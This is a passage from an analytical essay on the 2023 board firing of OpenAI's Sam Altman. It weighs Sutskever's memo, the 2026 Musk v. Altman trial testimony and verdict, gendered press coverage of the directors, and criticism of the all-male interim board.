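The first detailed reconstruction came a year later, on 28 March 2025, when the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*. The excerpt traced the firing largely to complaints from Murati and Sutskever. According to TBPN Digest, Murati told the directors that Altman's management style had caused years of dysfunction, and that Brockman went over her head to him. The directors also discovered that Altman had not told them about a test Microsoft had run in India.

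In a podcast interview, Hagey named the long dispute over board seats as another cause. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* attributes the firing to that dispute and to specific occasions when the directors felt misled. This makes it harder to see the directors as disinterested overseers, because they were competing with Altman for control of the board while judging him.

Hagey relied on insiders, and readers had to take her word for what those insiders told her. At Sutskever's deposition that October, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever, who had never spoken to Hagey, about two of her sentences.

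Hagey had written that Sutskever was waiting for the board's dynamics to allow Altman's replacement. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed this and explained that he had been waiting until a majority of the directors was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Departures from the board in 2023 produced that majority. He had been considering the removal for "at least a year", though he objected to the word "planning" because the removal had not been feasible before. He denied Hagey's claim that he had expected the employees to cheer. She had therefore exaggerated his optimism but was right about why he waited, which is the more important point. Loeber, who guessed the day after the firing that the departures had made it possible, was also right.

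### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's memo to the independent directors is probably the best evidence of motive, because he wrote it before the firing, when nobody had a public explanation to defend. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He answered "Termination" when asked in the deposition what he had wanted the directors to do about it.

Most of the episodes that came up in the deposition concern how Altman treated colleagues:

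- Altman told Sutskever and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- He played Murati off against Daniela Amodei, who later helped to start Anthropic.
- He gave no clear answer when her brother Dario Amodei demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired.
- He subtly retaliated against Murati after she criticised him.
- He lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon thought of a safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, one of the company's models.

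The complaint about Dario Amodei fits poorly with the suspicion that the firing served Anthropic, the company he went on to lead. Sutskever testified that Amodei's conditions seemed unfair and that Altman should have "rejected them outright".

Sutskever was not an ally of Toner's either. He thought that her paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and he discussed her removal with Altman and supported it "at least at one point". In 2023, he had seldom dealt with her or McCauley before he talked to Toner about Altman's management, and he had only "vague knowledge" of her connection to Open Philanthropy. The two directors therefore seem unlikely to have converted him to their philosophy. Two years after the firing, OpenAI's lawyer nevertheless asked him several questions about that connection, tracing it from Toner through Karnofsky to the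 Amodeis, apparently because the company still thought Toner's ties might help its case.

Only the complaint about GPT-4 Turbo bears directly on safety, and it is one of the least well supported. Sutskever heard it from Murati and never asked Kwon about it. Under questioning, he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. But safety did matter to him. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes his view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI". He seems to have meant that a company building AGI needs a leader whose word people can rely on, rather than that the company was building it too fast.

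The memo records the grievances of Sutskever and Murati, but D'Angelo's role makes it less likely that Toner and McCauley seized on it for reasons of their own. D'Angelo had the weakest ties to effective altruism of the directors, and he seems to have been the one collecting the evidence. Sutskever thought D'Angelo had "most likely" requested the memo, by asking Sutskever whether he had screenshots.

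The documentary record is also incomplete. Sutskever sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman, which his lawyers had not given to Musk's side at the time of the deposition.

### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, a few weeks before Musk's lawsuit reached a jury, The New Yorker published a 16,000-word article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They discussed it with a legal scholar in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said that he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people, read previously undisclosed internal memos, and obtained over 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague of Altman's.

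The memos came from Sutskever and Dario Amodei, among others. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei had left OpenAI before Toner joined its board, so she did not influence what he recorded there. But his evidence is less independent than this suggests, because he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors and shares the fear of catastrophic AI that critics held against Toner and McCauley. Murati is a more useful witness for testing the ideological account, since nobody has linked her to the movement.

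Semafor also reported that people close to Altman doubted whether they could trust him with the technology as well as the company. If some directors shared these doubts, their distrust of Altman and their concern about AI would have reinforced each other.

### What the witnesses told the jury

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission and enriching themselves, and he wanted the court to remove both men from their posts. His lawyers therefore had reason to present Altman as dishonest and the old board as a watchdog he had evaded. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to damage a competitor to his own AI company. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* observed that testimony kept returning to whether anyone could trust either man.

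Jurors watched recorded depositions from Murati, Toner and McCauley on 6 and 7 May, while Musk's lawyers were presenting their case. They also called Schizer, the expert on nonprofit boards. Sutskever testified on 11 May, and Altman testified in his own defence the next day.

| Witness | Side the testimony mostly helped | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Musk | Had supplied many of the complaints herself |
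| Helen Toner | Musk | Was defending her own vote |
| Tasha McCauley | Musk | Was defending her own vote |
| David Schizer | Musk | Had earned at least $300,000 from Musk's lawyers |
| Ilya Sutskever | Musk on Altman's honesty; OpenAI on Musk's wish for control | Holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Was a defendant and could have lost his job |

Toner testified that the discussions about firing Altman began in part when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she said there was "no one single cause", and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She repeated under oath that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. In testimony quoted by the Daily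 Journal, a legal newspaper, she said she had been used to the board not being informed about things. This suggests a long-standing problem, but it may also make readers wonder why the directors put up with it for so long.

McCauley testified to having "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, his lies, and what senior executives were telling the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. She said other people at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. In *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, Atkins (2026) presented this as the main point of McCauley's testimony.

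McCauley also gave a possible origin for some of the language in the early coverage. She said that after the firing, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." She did not claim to have heard a call herself. At least two employees asked Sutskever about a "coup" that week, and if the reports were accurate, they may have picked up the word from Altman or Brockman.

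Murati's testimony matched that of the two former directors, although she had not voted for the firing and had worked to reverse it. She was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said he had at times deceived her and other executives.

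Sutskever confirmed in court what he had written in the memo. Reuters reported that he had also talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman. He said that Musk's push for a controlling stake in OpenAI had "felt aggressive", and that he had signed the staff letter supporting Altman to try to save the company. His testimony hurt both sides, which usually makes a witness easier to believe, although his own stake in the company gave him good reason to want OpenAI to win.

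Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of any of this. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume certain facts and say what a proper nonprofit board would do. In one hypothetical, Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told people that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also said it was unacceptable for a chief executive to give the board incomplete or unreliable information.

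OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI. Schizer fairly replied that he didn't need to know about AI to judge a board's responsibilities. The weak point of his evidence was the assumption about GPT-4 Turbo, since Sutskever had already admitted not knowing whether the model went through the review. Schizer's opinion supports the principle that directors may fire a chief executive who misleads them, but it can't establish that Altman misled the board.

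### Altman's answers

Molo began cross-examining Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes, according to Quartz (2026). Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had told him little except that he had not been forthcoming with them. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations and attributed his conflict with the board to "misunderstandings". He said, "I was not trying to deceive the board."

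Altman's complaint about the lack of an explanation is consistent with WilmerHale's finding that the directors gave him no chance to answer their concerns. His denial of any intent to deceive can also be reconciled with some of the evidence. A manager who tells each colleague what they want to hear may not think of it as lying, even if they later compare notes and conclude that he lied. But when Altman spoke of "misunderstandings", he was disputing whether the directors had good reason to disbelieve him, not claiming that they had fired him to hold back AI.

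### The verdict

The trial ended without a decision on any of this. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict, but she accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk announced that he would appeal. The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form that jurors had answered only the questions about the time limit. They did not decide the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to betray its mission, or OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

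The question the jurors answered was not about the firing. They evidently believed that Musk had known about the conduct he was complaining of for more than three years when he sued in 2024, so they must have had events from 2021 or earlier in mind. A decision on the merits would not have settled whether the directors were right about Altman either, because Musk's claims were about the misuse of a charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors did not decide that, and they did not clear Altman of lying to his board.

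### Which portrayals survive

The claim that effective altruists hijacked OpenAI is the hardest to defend. It could be true only if WilmerHale, four witnesses with conflicting interests and a memo written before the firing were all misleading about the motive in the same way. The portrayal of Toner as "ringleader" is almost as hard to defend, because Sutskever had wanted Altman out for at least a year and approached her, Murati supplied most of the screenshots, and D'Angelo probably asked for them.

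A milder version of the ideological account remains plausible. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Someone less worried about AI might have given Altman another warning. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee whom Musk's lawyers also called, said the directors who came after the firing lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Toner's interest that weekend in a merger with Anthropic could suggest that she cared more about who would develop AI safely than about OpenAI itself, but Sutskever recalled that none of the other directors opposed the idea of a merger.

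The charge that the directors were inexperienced has more support now than it did in 2023, because WilmerHale and Sutskever both concluded that they had rushed. There is also now good evidence that the directors were acting as overseers when they fired Altman. Whether he deserved to lose his job is still an open question, because no court has ruled on it and OpenAI has not released the fullest investigation.

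News coverage began to change well before the trial. In May 2024, after Toner's podcast interview, Fortune (2024) wrote that the lack of an explanation had made it look as though "a bunch of clumsy amateurs" had wronged Altman, and that people now knew much more. By 2026, reporters mostly identified Toner and McCauley by their board seats and votes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) called Altman's critics "former OpenAI board members", and neither The Mendocino Voice nor Ortutay and O'Brien mentioned effective altruism. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that the trial had inspired many internet jokes, but the jokes were about Altman.

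This is a small sample, and the change does not necessarily mean that journalists had reconsidered the two women. Court reporters normally introduce witnesses by their connection to the case, and a trial about Altman's honesty drew attention to him. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) mentioned Toner as one of several former colleagues whose testimony Musk's lawyers had used against Altman.

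The press had also begun to use some of the language of conspiracy about Sutskever. Republic World reported in a headline that he spent a year building a "dossier" on Altman, and Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. In his deposition, Sutskever had given a less dramatic account, saying he spent a year thinking about the removal.

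## Whether the women were treated differently from the men

Two men and two women cast the four votes to remove Altman, so the coverage of them can be compared. AKAS's counts of quotes don't show how the press described each director, so the comparison has to come from individual articles. It is rough because the four directors differed in much more than their sex.

### How reporters described the four directors

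Most reports introduced all four directors by their jobs. The day after the firing, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) identified D'Angelo as the head of Quora, Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, Toner as a director of strategy at Georgetown, and McCauley as an entrepreneur who was also a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* gave similar descriptions, but listed degrees only for McCauley, in electrical engineering and robotics.

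This even treatment came partly from OpenAI, because reporters borrowed the company's descriptions of the directors, which treated men and women alike. Fortune (2023) attributed its descriptions, including "tech entrepreneur Tasha McCauley", to the company, and Fox Business used almost the same words.

Summaries of the whole board were less careful. *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board* (Goswami and Capoot, CNBC) said the old board "included academics and researchers", while the new directors had extensive backgrounds in business and technology. This contrast made the old board look more academic than it was, because D'Angelo sat on both boards and the same article listed McCauley as a former chief executive of GeoSim Systems, a company that models cities. In *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, MacLellan (2023) complained that the board lacked "heavy hitters", which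 was as dismissive of D'Angelo and Sutskever as of the two women.

CNBC also has the clearest example of a reporter identifying McCauley through her husband. The article's profile of her said she was married to "actor and filmmaker Joseph Gordon-Levitt", but the article mentioned no other director's spouse. This detail came after her professional history, so it did not define her, but it was irrelevant to the firing. Fox Business, Lichtenberg and Ivanova, MacLellan, Roberts and Tangermann all named McCauley without mentioning Gordon-Levitt.

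Gordon-Levitt's fame probably explains much of this. He is better known than any of the four directors, and a male director married to a film star might have had the same sentence in his profile. In a blog passage about support for AI regulation, collected under the title *Tasha McCauley*, the writer instead identifies Gordon-Levitt through McCauley, calling him a "long-time effective altruist" whose wife was one of the directors who voted Altman out. A husband's views are poor evidence of his wife's, but his might have made the marriage seem relevant to her motives.

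CNBC's profile of Sutskever was in some ways more personal than its profile of McCauley. It reported that he had officiated at Brockman's wedding and that a plea from Brockman's wife had helped persuade him to support Altman again. If a reporter had written that Toner changed her mind partly because of a plea from a colleague's husband, critics would probably have called the report sexist.

Writers who discussed the directors' beliefs were cool toward the women but openly mocked Sutskever. Roberts mentioned Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism but not their jobs. He ridiculed only Sutskever, citing as an example of his "cult-like behavior" The Atlantic's report that Sutskever had led a chant of "Feel the AGI!" at a company party. Tangermann called Sutskever "eccentric". VICE later described him as bracing for Judgment Day and said he had sounded "bonkers" when he talked of building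 a bunker before releasing AGI.

People speculated that D'Angelo had acted out of commercial rivalry, since he also ran the chatbot platform Poe. Fox Business reported that he reposted a defence by Amjad Masad, the chief executive of the coding company Replit, who rejected the idea that D'Angelo "went crazy" or was being vindictive over "some feature overlap". The other three directors were suspected of acting on their beliefs. These suspicions matched what people knew about each director more closely than they matched the directors' sex.

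The men received more credit for talent. *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) described Sutskever's part in a breakthrough in image recognition and quoted Musk calling him the "linchpin" of OpenAI's success. The Information reported that D'Angelo had a reputation for stubbornness among Quora employees, one of whom said nobody there had ever changed his mind, but it also reported that people considered him a brilliant engineer. By contrast, Robison introduced Toner in December as "a 31-year-old academic from Australia" who had quickly acquired a poor reputation online. Al-Sibai also called her an academic, though an admiring one-liner described her as "all class" in her first interview.

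The greater attention to the men's achievements is perhaps the best evidence in these articles that the women were treated differently, since a reader could think that two remarkable men and two obscure women had fired Altman. But Sutskever had helped to start the modern AI boom and D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer, while Toner was little known outside AI policy, so even an unbiased reporter would have had more to write about the men's achievements.

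### Who got the blame

In November 2023 most of the personal blame went to Sutskever. Mollman called him "the man at the center" of the shake-up, Roberts wrote that he had reportedly led the "coup", and Tangermann that he had reportedly spearheaded it. Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* attributed the biggest part in "briefly overthrowing Altman" to him. If reporters had been looking for a woman to blame, one would expect the opposite. Later testimony has largely confirmed the reporters' judgement of his role.

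By the following May the emphasis had changed. Hetzner called Toner one of the "ringleaders", and a photo caption in his article described Altman as someone "who she briefly ousted as CEO". The wording is probably careless rather than hostile, but it attributed a joint decision to her alone. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*, also from 2024, presented her and McCauley much more sympathetically, as the "first victims" of Altman's return to power.

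Sutskever's public regret is one reason the blame shifted away from him. Three days after the firing, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that he was threatening to quit unless the board resigned, though he was still on it. CNBC then described him as having "aligned himself, for a time" with the directors who ousted Altman, as if he had followed the others. It described Toner as "one of the directors involved in pushing Altman out". The difference is unfair to her given what is now known about who started the discussions, but reporters in November 2023 knew that Sutskever had changed sides and had not seen his memo.

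D'Angelo had also become useful to the people who wanted Altman back. He stayed on the board and reportedly played a major role in the negotiations, so reporters had a reason to write about what he might do next. Some of their coverage was still critical. The Information called him "The Quiet Silicon Valley Insider Complicating Sam Altman's Return" in a headline, and *A profile of Adam D'Angelo, who will remain on OpenAI's board*, Ben's Bites' summary of a Bloomberg profile, noted that he was keeping his seat even though he had voted for the firing and ran a competitor to ChatGPT.

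Toner had published the disputed paper, had quarrelled with Altman about it, and was the first of the four to give interviews. McCauley was also a woman with ties to effective altruism and had cast the same vote, but she had published no such paper, said almost nothing in public, and received far less personal criticism than Toner. Sex alone therefore can't explain why Toner became so prominent, though it may have affected the tone of the coverage once she was.

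### Four articles coded

In a content analysis, researchers decide in advance which features to look for and then record whether each text contains them. As an illustration, the table shows the results of applying this method to four of these articles (Lichtenberg and Ivanova; Roberts; Fox Business; Goswami and Capoot). It gives the number of articles that name each director and the number that include each kind of description. "Belief label" means a phrase that ties the director personally to effective altruism or to cult-like devotion, and "own part in the firing" means something the article attributes to that director individually, not to the board.

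| Director | Articles naming the director | Job or company role | Spouse | Belief label | Own part in the firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Adam D'Angelo | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasha McCauley | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Helen Toner | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Together, the rows contain seven descriptions of men and eight of women. All seven descriptions of the men include a job, compared with six of the eight descriptions of the women. The articles single out a man for his part in the firing in four of the seven descriptions, and a woman in one of the eight. All four of the men's cases concern Sutskever, so these totals don't show that the press blamed men more. D'Angelo's row is more like McCauley's than Sutskever's.

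The results also depend on small decisions about the categories. The table counts only a director's own spouse. If it counted any wife or husband, Sutskever would get a 1 in the spouse column for the plea from Brockman's wife, and the difference between the sexes would almost disappear. A stricter coder might also give Sutskever a belief label for his work on preventing dangerous superintelligence, which the table treats as part of his job. The table covers only four articles, two of them from Fortune, so it can illustrate the coverage but is too small to measure it.

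### Shivon Zilis and the "mother of Musk's kids"

A later headline more plainly defined a woman by her family. When Shivon Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board eight months before the firing, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, ABC7 News's headline called her a "former Open AI board member and mother of Musk's kids". Piedmont Exedra published the same report, from the local news service Bay City News, as *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Its headline referred to her "OpenAI board role" and her tensions with Altman, so the difference came from whoever wrote the headlines.

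Two publications for lawyers left Shivon Zilis's name and her seat on the board out of their headlines. *Mother Of Musk's Kids Defends Role As OpenAI Liaison* (Atkins, 2026) and *Mother of Musk's children testifies about OpenAI origins at US trial* (Miller, 2026) identified her only in the text. The Washington Post's headline was "She had four kids with Elon Musk. Now she's central to his courtroom fight" (quoted in *Elon Musk's partner Shivon Zilis testifies about their 4 children*, Vogel, 2026).

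Readers did need to know about the relationship. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's credibility with messages that appeared to show Zilis telling him about the company's decisions after he had left its board. Miller reported that Zilis spent hours disputing that she had been his informant. Zilis also testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was a director, and jurors could hardly judge whether this was true without knowing how close the two were.

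*Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that Zilis told a friend in February 2023 that she would have to resign from the board, because nothing could be done when "the father of your babies" starts a competing business. She was sorry to go, and called the board seat "a nice way to maintain contribution while raising kids".

Still, "mother" is an odd word to use when the problem was divided loyalty. Zilis had worked at three of Musk's companies, and "Musk adviser" or "Musk's partner" would have better explained why she might favour him. A headline about her children also leaves out her vote for the 2023 Microsoft deal, which Musk described as the moment when OpenAI's other founders "stole the charity". That vote made her evidence awkward for Musk as well as for OpenAI.

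Reporters occasionally applied the same kind of label to Musk. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*, called him "the father of Zilis's four children", though the headline still described her as his companion. In October, when the couple separated, Raw Story ran a much worse headline, *'Hurting': Elon Musk breaks up with birthing partner as she leaks texts* (2026), and named Zilis only in the article itself. The story had to mention the relationship, but "birthing partner" was demeaning and also wrong, since the term normally means the person who supports a mother during labour.

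Her case is not evidence of how the press treated Toner and McCauley in 2023, when the circumstances were different. But it is a useful contrast to CNBC's line about Gordon-Levitt, which was milder than any of these headlines, though less relevant to the news.

### Remarks on the witnesses' manner

Bay City News also wrote in its report for The Mendocino Voice (2026) that McCauley "appeared nervous" and that her testimony was at times "halting", while it described David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit boards, as "genial and straightforward". The two descriptions look like the familiar stereotype of the anxious woman and the confident man.

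The contrast has ordinary explanations. Jurors saw McCauley in a recorded deposition about her own disputed decision, whereas Schizer appeared in person as a paid expert explaining his field. The same news service had written the day before that Zilis "walked firmly to the stand", spoke "crisply and directly" and stayed composed during a long cross-examination, so its reporters were evidently willing to describe a woman as confident. Jurors consider a witness's manner when deciding whom to believe, so reporters have good reason to mention it. They have less reason to mention that Zilis was "dressed all in black", and the report on Schizer did not describe his clothes.

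### Academic research and a better test

Academic research suggests that some of these suspicions are reasonable. *She'-E-Os* (Lee and James, 2007), a study of executive appointments announced by American companies, found that share prices reacted more negatively when women were appointed chief executive than when men were, and that news articles about the women emphasized their gender. Very few women became chief executives in the period studied, so a handful of cases could have strongly influenced the results.

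*A Large-Scale Test of Gender Bias in the Media* (Shor, van de Rijt and Fotouhi, 2019) compared coverage of women and men of similar age and occupational standing, using a sample of more than 20,000 successful people and over 2,000 news sources. The women attracted more public interest than the men, as measured by web searches, but received less coverage. This weakens the common defence that reporters merely reflect who holds important jobs and whom readers care about, though the study measured the amount of coverage rather than its tone.

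The largest body of evidence on tone is about politicians. Van der Pas and Aaldering (2020), in *Gender Differences in Political Media Coverage*, combined 90 studies covering more than 25,000 politicians. On average, reports about women focused more on their appearance and personal lives, and were more negative about their chances of winning. CNBC's sentence about McCauley's marriage fits that pattern. But we can't infer from an average across thousands of politicians why a particular journalist wrote a particular sentence, and company directors don't run for office or seek publicity as politicians do.

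A proper study of the OpenAI case would collect every article about the firing from a fixed list of outlets and dates, with opinion pieces in a separate category. Researchers should count a syndicated report once but code each of its headlines, since the Zilis coverage shows how much headlines can differ. Two people should code each text independently, preferably with names and pronouns hidden, and publish how often they agreed.

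The sample would need to be far larger than four articles. Suppose reporters mention a spouse in 5 per cent of descriptions of men and 15 per cent of descriptions of women. Researchers would need about 140 independent descriptions of each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. There are hundreds of reports on the firing, but many copied from one another, so finding that many independent descriptions would be difficult.

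Even thousands of articles would describe only two men and two women. If the press treated Toner more harshly than D'Angelo, the study could not separate the effect of her sex from the effects of her paper, her interviews and her departure from the board. Researchers would have to add other companies whose directors removed a well-known chief executive, and compare men and women who had similar jobs and roles in the decision.

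An experiment could test for bias more directly. Researchers could give journalists the same facts about a director who had helped fire a popular founder, with a man's name in half the copies and a woman's in the other half, and ask for a headline and a short profile. If they assigned the names at random, a consistent difference in the results would be good evidence of bias, because everything else about the director would be the same.

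## The reception of the all-male board

The board that succeeded Toner and McCauley's had no women, which is easier to establish than whether newspapers treated the two directors unfairly. Critics attacked the new board within days, and two members of Congress joined them in December 2023. OpenAI replied that the three men were only a starting point, a claim that can now be checked against three years of appointments.

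### "All of humanity"

Many critics pointed first to OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Ashley Mayer, who runs a venture capital firm, was glad for the employees that Altman had returned, but wrote on X that the happy ending was "three white men on a board charged with ensuring AI benefits all of humanity". Adamczyk and Abrams, who quoted her in Fortune, argued that this board mattered more than most because it had unusual control over its company and because the biases of people who build AI end up in their products.

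*OpenAI's technology is upending our everyday lives*, Thorbecke's analysis for CNN, reported similar objections from two AI researchers. Joy Buolamwini pointed out that AI systems already help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or medical insurance, and argued that the people overseeing them should reflect the communities affected. Margaret Mitchell, who founded Google's Ethical AI team, said OpenAI's mission reminded her of a "White savior complex", in which white people assume they know what is best for others. She suggested giving a working artist a board seat, since artists were already fighting AI companies over the copying of their work.

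Directors who owe their duty to humanity have to judge who might get hurt, and three men from American business and government could easily overlook someone, though no board of three or eleven can represent eight billion people. The argument explains biased products less well. Adamczyk and Abrams noted that OpenAI's systems had already given biased answers, but the board at the time was one-third women. That board was entirely white by the time of the firing, and few people had complained. VentureBeat observed that hardly anyone had examined the directors before they dismissed Altman.

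Fortune also called board diversity a key driver of company performance. This is an odd argument to make about OpenAI, whose directors had a duty to its mission rather than to shareholders.

Summers was an awkward choice for a board that had just lost its women. In 2005, as president of Harvard, he seemed to suggest that innate differences between the sexes held women back in science and engineering. He apologised, and left the post the following year. A remark from 18 years earlier is weak evidence of how someone will oversee an AI company, but OpenAI could have expected people to bring it up.

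Several prominent women in AI, including the researcher Timnit Gebru, told WIRED that they would not consider a seat on the board. Fortune took the refusals as a sign that OpenAI might struggle to recruit. The refusals suggest that some of OpenAI's fiercest critics would be missing from any board it built, but they don't excuse the all-male board, because there is no report that the company had approached any of these women.

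In mid-December, the House Democrats Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee urged Altman and the directors to diversify the board "expeditiously". They wrote that the next appointments would show whether OpenAI was "sincere about its DEI commitments" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to TheHub.news. They were at least as concerned about race as about sex, and linked the industry's lack of diversity to discrimination by AI systems. Altman and Taylor replied on 5 January that a diverse board was a top priority and that they had hired a search firm, according to Republic World's *OpenAI answers CBC concerns on lack of diversity in board* (2024). Cleaver and Lee may have made the company act faster, but it had promised diversity two weeks before they wrote.

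### An "initial" board

On the day OpenAI formally reinstated Altman, it published messages from him and Taylor. Altman called the three men the "new initial board" and gave them the task of building "a board of diverse perspectives". Taylor promised directors whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy". Taylor (2023) added on X that he already had a full set of commitments and intended to step away once the transition was over.

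OpenAI had a good case for starting with a small board. Nearly all of its staff had threatened to leave, and appointing a few acceptable people could end the crisis faster than assembling a full board. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), Greg Lau, who advises companies on their boards, said that Summers and Taylor would "bring a sense of order". MacLellan expected the board to grow but still thought OpenAI had sent "a damning message by not prioritizing diversity first".

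Toner and McCauley helped choose their successors. Altman thanked them and D'Angelo for helping to reach the agreement, and Taylor and Summers later wrote in The Economist that the old board, including both women, had asked them to serve. The two women were under great pressure by then, so their consent doesn't show that they liked the result. But it is misleading to suggest that three men simply pushed them out and took over.

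Elon Musk rejected the critics' premise. According to CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, when the Bloomberg presenter Emily Chang wrote that one of OpenAI's biggest tasks was to find women for the board, Musk replied that directors needed to understand AI deeply and stand up to Altman.

By that standard the interim board was arguably worse than the old one. Sutskever, who understood the technology best, had lost his seat, and Lau thought the new board needed people who knew more about AI. D'Angelo had stood up to Altman once, but Taylor and Summers had joined as part of a deal to bring Altman back. Some governance experts wanted nearly the opposite of what Musk wanted. Patricia Lenkov, who recruits directors, told MacLellan that the board had to communicate its "unequivocal support for Sam Altman".

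### The women on Microsoft's list

Text messages that emerged at the trial in May 2026 show that the people negotiating Altman's return had thought of many women for the board. On 21 November 2023, the day of the deal, Altman was discussing possible directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. GeekWire named 14 people, ten of them women, who came up before Altman proposed the final three. The 14 include Scott, who suggested himself as a joke.

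They gave commercial reasons for rejecting people. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and to Bing Gordon, a man who had sat on Amazon's board for 14 years, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott and Smith praised other women, with Scott calling Belinda Johnson, a former Airbnb executive, "great" and Smith describing Leslie Kilgore, formerly of Netflix, as "incredibly smart, firm, practical".

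By evening, Altman had nevertheless proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" and too risky. Altman didn't defend the choice but wrote that he would accept it because he wanted to save the company.

Nothing GeekWire quotes suggests that anyone rejected a candidate for being a woman. The old directors also had to agree to the new ones, and they presumably wanted people independent of Altman. CoinGape mentioned reports that Laurene Powell Jobs and Marissa Mayer, whose names had appeared in the press, were too close to him. Yet Altman and the Microsoft executives don't seem to have remarked that the final three were all men. The shortage of time better explains the board's small size than its lack of women.

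The messages also support an objection that critics could hardly have made in 2023. Altman was helping to pick the people who would supervise him, and was asking Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, whether it could "live with" them. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Replacing one of the three men with a woman from the same list would not have made the board more independent.

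### The loss of women and the loss of safety expertise

Critics of the interim board often treated the loss of women and the loss of AI safety expertise as one problem. Adamczyk and Abrams complained that the deal had left women out and that "safety-conscious" directors were departing. MacLellan was more careful, listing the lack of diversity and the lack of expertise as separate faults. OpenAI could have filled its board with women from banking and retail who knew little about AI safety, or with safety researchers who were all men.

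Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI during the firing and later joined its AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified at the trial that the new directors' lack of comparable safety experience had worried her, The Mendocino Voice reported. She also said the company was becoming less focused on research and more focused on products. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, and she left.

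The directors' careers support what Campbell said, although Musk's lawyers had called her and she may have resented losing her team. Taylor had run software companies and Summers was an economist, while Toner had spent years on AI policy and Sutskever had spent his career building AI systems. Anyone who missed Toner's expertise should have missed Sutskever's at least as much, and his departure did not change the number of women on the board. Luccioni's argument that women are relatively numerous in AI ethics and safety does link the loss of expertise to the loss of women, because a company that recruits from that field will probably find women there.

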